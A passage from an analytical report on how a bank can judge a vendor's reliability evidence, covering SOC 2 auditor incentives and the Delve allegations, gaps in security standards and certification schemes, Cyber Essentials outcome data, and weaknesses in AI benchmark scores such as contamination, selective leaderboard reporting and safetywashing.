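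In Gujarat, too, someone other than the client chose the auditor, and auditors reported more honestly. But the researchers there wanted accurate readings, whereas a tool provider's customers want a clean report quickly. An auditor that gets most of its work through one provider may have even more to lose from being strict than one that deals with each client separately, because if it upsets the provider, it could lose all of those clients at once.

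Accountants were complaining about this market before the scandal that made it notorious. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* cited an auditor who said that any five reports from some firms would be identical apart from the client's logo. Established audit firms lose business to these cheaper competitors, so they have a financial interest in criticizing them. The tool providers reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

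### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a compliance software company, had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation. In March 2026, anonymous authors accused it of faking compliance work for hundreds of customers. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes the accusers as former customers who had compared notes. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking vendors, and he stresses that the allegations were still unproven when he wrote in May.

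The accusers say that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the company's name and logo changed. They also say that draft reports contained test procedures and conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence, and that some board minutes were invented. They say a customer's public page advertising its security could go live the first time the customer logged in. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that reports marked controls as effective although evidence on access reviews, activity logs or incident response tests was missing.

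Delve denies the allegations. It says that it doesn't issue audit reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions. It also says that what its accusers call pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates. It compares itself to tax preparation software, according to Infinity Compliance, and says an internal investigation found that a malicious actor had posed as a customer. In The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, the company attributes the posts to "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context".

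The similarity of the reports is weaker evidence than it sounds. Companies that use the same software may well have similar controls, and an auditor can test each one properly and still describe the results in standard wording. Shared grammatical errors would show that people copied text, but not that auditors skipped the tests. The allegation about timing is more serious. In a Type II opinion, the auditor states that controls worked throughout a period, so no auditor can honestly reach that conclusion before the period ends. Using a template would not explain reaching it early. If Delve's account is right, though, the accusers may have mistaken a blank form for a finished report. The dated drafts and the auditors' test records would settle this.

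### What has happened since

Delve and its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, parted ways in early April. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve apologised for operational gaps during its rapid growth, said it had "pushed hard on automation", and offered every customer a free new audit and security test through a new network of auditors. The apology did not amount to an admission of fraud. If Delve published how many of the new audits reached a different conclusion from the old ones, outsiders would have something close to Gujarat's repeated readings, though they might reasonably want someone other than Delve to pick the auditors. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three customers, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, that announced they were moving to rival platforms.

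Delve is also being sued over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to train AI models. According to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, one of the suits brought by people affected by the breach names both Delve and a software company whose compliance Delve had reportedly certified. The first suit against Mercor reached a federal court in California on April 1, ComplianceHub.Wiki reports. A complaint is one side's account, but plaintiffs can use a lawsuit to force a company to hand over records that its customers never see. State boards of accountancy can act against auditors who break professional standards, and the AICPA says that unlicensed people who sign such reports as accountants violate state law.

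The AICPA has mostly responded through peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. In May it alerted reviewers to the risks of high-volume SOC 2 work, as the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may now compare several of its audits, often about five. If they find identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures, they will probably conclude that the audits broke professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed audits. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of such reviews in June.

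This would probably catch a firm that copied everything. But the AICPA requires a peer review only once every three years. A firm that signs 1,000 reports a year would sign 3,000 between reviews, so a check of five covers one report in 600, compared with one reading in five in Gujarat. If the firm cut corners on a tenth of its reports, a random check of five would include none of them 59% of the time. Comparing reports also detects only copying, and a firm that did no testing could have a language model write each client a different report.

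Buyers may not see the review's result either. Secureframe, which itself sells compliance software, points out that accounting firms can keep their peer review results out of the AICPA's public database. Grossman's reasoning about unlabelled boxes suggests that buyers should assume the worst of a firm that does this, but a security team busy vetting the vendor may never look up the vendor's auditor.

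The AICPA is also revising its rules. Clarified guidance on auditors' independence in this kind of work took effect in June, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In the autumn, the AICPA proposed new criteria for judging controls, with comments open until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A second proposal deals with how reports describe a company's systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Better criteria could make the reports more useful, but the company being audited would still hire the auditor.

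### Payment, choice and re-checking

| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | GCC High | Delve, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Microsoft, from a list of approved firms | The customer, through Delve's network |
| Who checked the audit | Almost nobody | FedRAMP's staff | Peer reviewers, every three years |
| Early warning | Fees below the cost of the work | Missing diagrams | Identical text, conclusions before evidence |

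The audited party paid for the audit in all three cases, but the size of the fee may matter as much as who pays it. If a public fund had offered Gujarat's auditors 24,000 rupees for work that cost 40,000, they would probably have invented readings too. A bank can ask what the vendor paid for its SOC 2 audit and how long the work took. A price too low to cover a week of an accountant's time is a bad sign, even if the auditor's opinion is favorable.

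Re-checking helps only if somebody can act on the result. FedRAMP's reviewers noticed the missing diagrams early, so a more thorough audit would have added little. A deadline might have helped, such as a rule that no further agency could install GCC High until Microsoft had supplied the diagrams. In Gujarat, the regulator could punish plants but had no readings it could trust. A day of repeat measurements at a few dozen plants would have shown years earlier how bad the audits were.

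Banks can turn a vendor away, a power that FedRAMP's reviewers had largely lost by 2024. But a SOC 2 report goes only to a restricted set of readers, and a customer who sees one report can't tell that hundreds of others have the same wording. A large bank with dozens of vendors has a better chance of noticing, because it can compare the reports it holds from the same auditor.

The bank can also repeat a small part of the audit. Its security team could pick a month from the audit period, ask the start-up for a list of everyone who left that month, and check when each person's access ended. If the auditor reported no exceptions but two of the ten people on the list can still log in, the bank has a reason to doubt both the start-up and its auditor.

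## Meeting a security standard and being secure

Suppose the bank repeats part of the start-up's audit and everything matches. The auditor did the work and reported it honestly, and the start-up meets the standard's written requirements. An intruder may still get in, because the standard may omit a risk, the audit may cover only part of the system, or the result may be out of date. The company may also have adopted a practice only on paper, with a written rule and a signed form but little change in what its staff do. The bank needs to know which of these gaps it faces, because a stricter auditor might catch a rule that nobody follows but can't add a missing risk to the standard.

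### Risks that a standard leaves out

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, looked for security problems that would remain even if an organisation followed a security standard perfectly. They studied three US standards, which protect federal tax records, payment-card data and the computers that run the electric grid. At least three of the six researchers read each standard line by line, and they kept a problem only if everyone who had read that standard agreed on it. They then showed some of the problems to four experts who work with the standards. An expert confirmed a problem if they had seen it cause trouble or could find its effects on a real network.

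| Standard | Requirements | Problems found | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 problems they saw, but the researchers had favoured the most serious ones, so that rate may not hold for all 148. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine. He had helped write the grid standards, so he may have been defending his own work. But he also knew the other grid standards, which he said cover some of what this one leaves out.

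The problem he did confirm is a clear case of an omitted risk. Power companies must keep 90 days of activity logs, although intruders can stay in a network unnoticed for years. Many devices on the grid can't store more than that. A company could copy its logs to a separate machine, but the expert said most are unwilling to, partly because regulators could fine them for faults in that machine too. Fines under the grid standards can reach $1 million a day.

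Sometimes a standard requires something harmful. The tax agency's rules require staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. Two of the payment-card checks apply only to companies that have installed certain monitoring tools, so a company can avoid failing them by not installing the tools.

Stevens and colleagues read the standards literally, as checklists. The standards' writers may not have intended this, but all four experts had seen auditors do the same. The study doesn't measure how often these problems lead to break-ins, and it doesn't compare compliant organisations with ones that follow no standard, which could well be less secure. Organisations may also do more than a standard requires, and a certificate doesn't show whether they do. New York City's security officials, for example, had a board that reviewed every request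 to install software, which the tax rules didn't require.

### Parts of the system that nobody examines

The American retailer Target passed a payment-card audit in September 2013. Two months later it suffered a breach that exposed 40 million cards. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) attributes the breach to insecure practices in Target's internal networks. The 2016 edition of the payment-card standard still applied only to the part of a network that holds card data. A company could pass with no protection anywhere else, although an attacker who got into an office computer might be able to reach the card data from there. The standard's council told Stevens and colleagues that the next edition would extend the rules to the whole network. Target's breach is consistent with this gap in the standard, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the gap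 was responsible, since a company's security can also get worse in two months.

An audit can also miss things that are within its scope. Shops that take cards online must show their bank that they meet the standard. Most fill in a questionnaire and pass a remote scan every quarter, and usually only those with more than a million card transactions a year need a visit from an auditor. Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 flaws to find out how few they would have to repair to pass the scan. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it was certified. The researchers used six scanning services, four of them on the industry's approved list. They made only the repairs that each service required, then ran the scan again.

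All six services passed the shop with between 7 and 25 of the detectable flaws still in place. Each scanner sent the shop more than 23,000 requests, but none detected that the shop sent customers' passwords unencrypted or that an attacker could send commands to its database through the login form. Price was a poor guide to quality. One service charged $495 a year for scans that ran on the same system and gave the same results as another company's $2,995 service.

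Some services also passed the shop despite what they had found. All six detected that the database was open to the internet, which should have failed the shop automatically, but four reported it as minor. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict scanner may lose customers, a problem that sellers of website seals also have. The payment-card council does test scanning companies before approving them, and it warns or removes some after complaints.

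The researchers also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 live websites that take card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed the sites were certified, because banks require it, but didn't confirm this. The figure depends heavily on one fault. About 63% of the sites loaded scripts from other companies without checking whether anyone had altered them, whereas 14% sent sensitive information unencrypted and 5% left a database port open.

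Sellers often have some control over what the assessor examines. Under the Common Criteria scheme for IT products, the seller writes the document that sets the boundary of the evaluation. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a catalogue of what goes wrong in these evaluations, explains that the seller can leave a feature outside the boundary or assume that another system will handle it. A product can therefore be certified even if nobody examined the features its customers use most. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, cite an analysis of a certified version of Windows that was evaluated on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile, which is true for few computers on the internet.

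Inside the boundary, testers examine some features more thoroughly than others. Patel, who tested products at an accredited laboratory, says a device that receives connections is easy to test because the tester's own computer starts each one. A device that makes the connections is much harder to test, and some products offer no good way to do it. The certificate records a pass in both cases. Testers also search for weaknesses less widely than a buyer might expect. For many products, they look up publicly known flaws and test whether an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment could exploit them. One certified PIN pad failed against an attack that needed only a small hole in its case and a paperclip.

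### Results that go out of date

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the maker releases a security update, customers have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that the certificate doesn't cover. Patel says the scheme has a procedure for extending certificates to minor updates, but that it is too slow to keep up with attackers. His account draws on work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he doesn't estimate how common the problems are.

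Janovsky and colleagues compared 5,356 certificates with the US government's public database of software flaws. They found at least one flaw in 88 of the 1,631 products with active certificates (5%) and in 274 of the 3,725 with archived ones (7%). The true shares are probably higher, because their software could match only 684 of the certificates to any product in the database.

Of the flaws the researchers found, 59% became public after the product was certified. More surprisingly, the other 41% were already public by then. Some of these may be errors, since about one in ten of the software's matches was wrong. But in one case the researchers checked by hand, the maker took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were public before it. In several others, the maker argued that a flaw was outside the certificate's scope and gave its reasons only in a confidential report.

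The study has no comparable group of uncertified products, so these figures don't show that certification is useless. It does compare certification levels, which differ in how closely the laboratory examines a product. Products certified at higher levels had about as many flaws as those at lower levels (a correlation of −0.02, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but their flaws were less severe on average (−0.28). Closer examination may therefore prevent some of the worst mistakes. However, the kinds of products also differ between levels, and more people look for flaws in popular products.

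A certificate can also go out of date without any change to the product. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in Infineon chips that could let an attacker work out the secret keys the chips generated. The chips were certified at high levels, and one certified in 2013 was in Estonia's national identity cards, which Estonians used to vote online. A warning went to all EU members in June 2017, but it named only two other products, and the Estonian government didn't learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before municipal elections. The flaw had been there all along, so a more recent audit under the same rules would probably have missed it too. Estonia mainly needed someone to tell it promptly which certified products contained the faulty code.

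### Practices that exist on paper

People don't always follow the rules a standard sets. The FTC, for example, accused TRUSTe of skipping the yearly rechecks it was supposed to do. A merchant that fills in the payment-card questionnaire could also break its rules unnoticed. The most detailed version for merchants has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues estimate that an outside scanner could check the answers to only 31 of them.

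Other organisations follow the rules mainly when an inspection is due. A payment-card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often put off fixing flaws found in security tests, then assign one or two people to the job full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. The auditor's report may be accurate for the week of the inspection, but customers rely on the company's security all year.

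Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tried to measure the effect of adopting security measures only on paper. They followed US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, nearly 5,900 of them by the final year, and counted the security technologies each one used, such as encryption and fingerprint readers. They compared these counts with a record of 938 breaches and found that hospitals with more security technology had more breaches.

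To explain this, they distinguish "substantive" adopters, which build security into their daily work, from "symbolic" ones, which adopt it mainly to look legitimate. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. In the group the researchers call symbolic, the odds of a breach grew about 6% faster every year for each additional technology. In the substantive group, they grew about 2% faster, which could be due to chance. The symbolic hospitals tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, and to belong to smaller chains.

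Angst and colleagues say they infer symbolic adoption and can't observe it. Nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the technology. The model used breaches to form the groups, so it isn't surprising that one group did worse. The hospitals in that group may have taken security seriously but had less money or fewer trained staff. Hospitals with more security tools may also detect breaches that others miss, which could explain why more technology was associated with more breaches. The researchers also counted a hospital chain's breach against every hospital in the chain, so the 938 breaches include some incidents many times. The study is consistent with paper-only adoption but is weak evidence of how common or harmful it is.

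### What counts as compliance theatre

Compliance theatre is a practice that an organisation keeps up to pass an assessment or reassure buyers, even though it does little or nothing to reduce the risk it is aimed at and the people responsible know this or have avoided finding out. People often use "theatre" for any security measure that fails, but the narrower definition is more useful. If the people responsible sincerely believe that an ineffective practice works, it is a mistake rather than theatre. A practice that does work isn't theatre either, because it makes customers safer even if the company cares only about the certificate.

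By this definition, TRUSTe's yearly rechecks were theatre for the members it skipped, if its managers knew it was skipping them. The scanning services that saw the open database and still passed the shop also come close, because their own reports listed the problem and the rules required them to fail the shop. Those services also missed the flaw in the login form, but that was just weak testing. A shop that reads such a report, leaves its database open and displays the certificate also takes part in the theatre.

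The standard requiring power companies to keep 90 days of logs is incomplete, but it isn't security theatre, because the logs are useful for investigating recent intrusions. Certifying the chips with the ROCA flaw wasn't theatre either, because there is no sign that the laboratories knew about the flaw at the time. Regular password changes are a harder case. If an agency's security staff know that the changes do harm and enforce them only to pass inspection, the practice meets the definition of theatre, but most of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the rule.

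Narrow boundaries become theatre when a seller deliberately leaves out the risky features and then advertises the certificate as if it covered the whole product. Patel reports that consultants sometimes aim for the smallest claim a laboratory will evaluate, but sellers who describe a small claim accurately deceive nobody. The hospital study can't show whether there was theatre, because it contains no information about what anyone knew. So most of this evidence shows incomplete standards, narrow scope or weak tests rather than theatre.

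A bank can check whether a start-up's security practices are only for show by asking when each one last changed something. If the start-up reviews its employees' access every quarter, the bank's security team could ask for the last five cases in which a review led to someone losing access. If a growing company has never had such a case, either it manages access unusually well or it isn't really reviewing it.

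### Cyber Essentials and the firms that choose it

The best evidence that a modest certificate can work comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that covers five kinds of technical protection against common attacks. DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, describes two levels. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certifier reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. The certificate lasts a year, which limits how outdated it can get.

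In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and that the government could now prove the scheme works. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* reports that an evaluation published the same day concluded that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including large ones that use other standards. Some of the evaluation's findings are opinions; CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) reports that 80% of those surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack. Insurance claims are better evidence because a claim usually means that something went wrong.

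But better-run organisations may simply be more likely to get certified. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations had a certificate in early 2024, less than 1% of the more than 5 million that could have applied. A group that small is unlikely to be typical. Suppose careful firms have a 0.5% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 4% chance, and the certificate has no effect on either. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, certified firms will claim at a rate of about 0.7% a year and the others at 3.3%. Differences in who applies would be enough to make the rate for certified firms about 80% lower.

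An earlier comparison did find that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones. According to CyberSmart, both groups held the same insurance policy. Differences in coverage therefore can't explain the result, but differences in how well the organisations were run could.

But self-selection can't make the gap between certified and uncertified firms larger than the gap between careful and careless ones, even if every certified firm is careful and every other firm is careless. For self-selection alone to produce a 92% difference, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. If they claim only five times as often, self-selection explains a difference of at most 80%, and something else must have cut the certified firms' claims by a further 60%. A twelvefold difference seems large for two broad groups of ordinary businesses, so the scheme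 probably does some good.

That "something else" may not be better security. Many certifiers include free insurance with the certificate, and an owner who forgets about free cover won't claim on it. The NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, therefore overstates the evidence when it presents the fall in claims as "92% More resilient" in its *Cyber Essentials FAQs*.

A company that requires all its partners to get certified provides a better test, because the certified group isn't limited to those who were already careful. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of advisers and reports about 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. IASME runs the scheme, so it has an interest in reporting good results. The figure also comes from the company itself, which may have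 made other improvements at the same time. Even so, it is stronger evidence than the insurance figures, and it concerns the level of the scheme that includes independent testing.

A randomised trial would be more convincing still. IASME says that a funded programme paid for 311 small and vulnerable organisations to get the Plus certificate. If such a programme had more applicants than places, it could choose among them at random and then compare those it certified with those it turned away. The trial would need to be larger than that programme, though. With 311 organisations in each group and a 2% yearly chance of a claim, about six uncertified organisations would claim in a year. If the certificate prevented 80% of claims, about one certified organisation would, and that difference could easily be luck.

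Self-selection is at least as serious a problem for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification decides which parts of its business to include and, after assessing its own risks, which protections it needs. Two certified companies may therefore have little in common, and researchers couldn't tell from a lower incident rate among certified companies which protections had helped, or whether any had. A good study would follow companies whose customers forced them to get certified, compare them with similar companies that faced no such demand, and count only incidents in the parts of the business that the certificate covers. The bank can at least check the scope on the start-up's certificate, which may cover the systems that run the refund agent or only the office where its engineers work.

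## Benchmark scores as evidence of reliability

A start-up can meet every security standard and still sell an agent that refunds the wrong charges. Benchmark scores are closer to what the bank wants to know, because they measure how often a model gets something right. Suppose the vendor's folder says the underlying model scored 94% on a test of mathematical reasoning. How useful that score is to the bank depends on what the test contains and on how many other scores the developer could have published instead.

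### How a developer arrives at a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability or other phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is the share of final answers that exactly match the correct ones. To produce a score, someone sends each question to the model with fixed instructions, marks the answers and averages the marks.

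Each of these steps involves decisions. For its leaderboard on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Scale Labs sets the randomness of the model's answers to zero where it can, asks for a final answer and a confidence level, and has another AI model compare the answer with the correct one. The instructions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, an earlier version of a test of very hard mathematics, limit how much text the model can read and write and require the answer as a short Python program. They also advise the model to plan and to check its answer before submitting. The same model might do worse without that advice.

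A developer that tests its own model can choose:

1. which tests to run;
2. which variant of the model to test, since it usually has several candidates by the end of training;
3. how many attempts the model gets at each question, and whether one correct attempt is enough;
4. what instructions and tools the model gets, such as a calculator;
5. which results to publish.

There are good reasons for many of these choices. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to test reasoning, not arithmetic. But a score with a calculator isn't comparable to one without. Reiter (2025) notes that when Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, the score was much lower than the one OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the set-up were perhaps justifiable but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

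Models' scores can be compared when an outside tester uses the same set-up for every model. But the bank's agent will run on the vendor's instructions and tools, which neither OpenAI nor Cuadron tested, so even an accurate score for the model is only a rough guide to the product built on it.

### Test questions in the training data

The text that language models learn from may contain benchmark questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. Suppose model A has seen none of a test's questions and can solve 80% of them. Model B can solve only 70%, but it has memorised the answers to half the test. Model B would get the memorised half right, plus 70% of the rest, and score 85%, five points above model A, even though it would score ten points below model A on new questions.

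Contamination has probably helped GSM8K scores rise over time. When researchers gave models a new set of similar questions, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues consider a likely sign of contamination. They still regard GSM8K as a generally valid test of school maths.

Developers can contaminate a test without meaning to. Copies of the questions may be on the web, and a developer may not recognise them all. Even a developer that removes every copy will tend to keep the training methods that raise its score and drop the others. After enough rounds, its methods suit that particular test, although the model has never seen a question from it.

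Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and marking the public ones with a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that makes copies easier to find. They also mention tests that generate new questions automatically. The fall in GSM8K scores is good evidence that fresh questions can reveal a problem that the old ones don't, but someone has to publish the comparison. Humanity's Last Exam has a secret set of questions, but Scale Labs says in its description of its method that it doesn't report results on them.

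Test questions are also hard to keep secret. If a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer receives every question a tester sends. Likewise, once the bank has run its disputed charges through the vendor's agent, it should assume that the vendor has them and pick new ones for the next test.

### Many private variants, one published score

Chatbot Arena was supposed to avoid stale questions by letting the public ask new ones. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were using its rankings to judge investments worth billions of dollars.

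The Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength π and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with a strength of 3 beats a model with a strength of 1 three times in four. The Arena converts these strengths into scores similar to chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased variants in the Arena and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote, so publishing only the best one makes a model look better than it is.

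*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test in which researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to the Arena without telling its operators. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, correctly points out that the two scores' margins of error overlap. Each margin was about 21 points either way, so identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can submit both copies and publish only one can choose whichever happened to score higher. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

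Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much testing several variants raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect. One passage of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

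The disagreement is partly about what to count. LMArena's 11-point figure includes only luck, which new votes correct. The simulation also includes real differences in how much voters like each variant, which new votes won't remove. LMArena considers selecting for these differences a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It benefits the bank only if the variant Arena voters prefer is also the more reliable one. Singh and colleagues submitted two variants of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. A developer choosing by Arena score would release the higher-scoring variant, regardless of what the other did better.

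Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few matches. LMArena denies favouring any developer. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had tested more unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 than for OpenAI or xAI.

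LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of the luck from the score. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish the scores of all variants and to cap how many each developer can test at once, for example at three. Publishing all the scores would help buyers more, because they could see how many variants the developer tested to get its best score.

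### Training for the leaderboard

Developers can also use the Arena's questions to prepare for it, because new visitors often repeat earlier ones. About 7% of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A company with many models in the Arena receives many more prompts than a university does. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data.

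To measure how useful data from the Arena is, the researchers gave three copies of a small model the same amount of further training but varied the share of Arena data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with an AI model as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

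| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the result doesn't apply to the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but by Goodhart's law that correlation might weaken once developers train for one of the two. The experiment supports the claim that training can raise a score without improving the model elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence of how much any developer's Arena score rose this way.

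Some of the gain may also be real. Training on Arena conversations may have made a model better at what Arena users ask for. That would help a company whose customers ask for similar things, though a bank's customers probably don't. Singh and colleagues note that Arena users are disproportionately software developers, who like puzzles and maths problems. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

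Arena scores can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in matches, usually without notice to their developers. Meanwhile the questions kept changing, and the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A year later, a model with excellent Russian that left the Arena in 2023 would have a lower score than it deserved. LMArena has agreed to mark retired models clearly.

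### Whether the test matches the claim

Even if a score is free of contamination and selective reporting, the bank still has to ask whether 94% on "mathematical reasoning" is evidence about anything it cares about. A test's construct validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as intelligence directly.

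Bean and colleagues used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found weaknesses in almost every one. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and some of that evidence was just the researchers' view that their design captured what users wanted.

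These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, and a vendor may well quote one of those.

A mismatch between a benchmark and a buyer's task can be hard to notice from the benchmark's name. Many benchmarks reuse questions from school exams. Exams taken without a calculator use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle the awkward numbers common in disputed card charges. Other benchmarks require answers in a strict format, and a model that understands the problem but gets the format wrong loses the point. The score then understates the model's reasoning, though the formatting errors may matter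 to a bank whose software needs that format.

Only 16% of the benchmarks came with error margins or statistical tests for comparing models. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four points either way. If one vendor's model scores 92% and another's 89%, the gap could easily be due to chance, so it isn't a good reason to buy one over the other.

A sample of the bank's own disputed charges is the closest thing to a valid benchmark for the refund agent. Bean and colleagues recommend choosing test items at random or from each important category, and note that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one.

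### Safety scores that follow general ability

Vendors also quote safety benchmarks, which seem more relevant to reliability than maths tests do. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such benchmarks measured anything that ordinary ability tests didn't. The models it tested are now long out of date, but its method is still useful.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the set of weights, PC₁, that made the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Each model's total is its capabilities score:

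capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table, so a model that was good at one test was usually good at the others. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

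Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general ability. Among tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's intentions, the correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations marked by AI models, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, less closely than MT-Bench did with general ability. Both alignment scores correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training as with general ability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, as it was going to do anyway, and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

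A safety gain can still be real when safety scores correlate with ability scores. Ren and colleagues write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. If a better model halves the refund agent's errors, cardholders benefit just as much as if the vendor had spent the money on a safety team. The correlation matters more to a buyer who has already seen the ability scores, because a safety score that follows them closely adds little new information. It also matters for risks that grow with ability, such as misuse, because a rising safety score might hide them.

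There are two further reasons to be cautious about the figures. First, MT-Bench and the Arena measure which answers people like, and few buyers would regard that as safety. Second, the 26 models ranged from a tiny Qwen model to some of the strongest downloadable models of the time, and almost any test will put the weak models at the bottom of such a wide range. A bank chooses among a few strong models, where the correlation could be much lower. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

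*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) states the complaint more generally, using two conditions from measurement theory. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. Many of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing* fail the second condition. A buyer can check the first without statistics. If a model does well on one maths benchmark and badly on three others, its high score probably has more to do with that benchmark than with the model's ability in maths.

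### Right once and right every time

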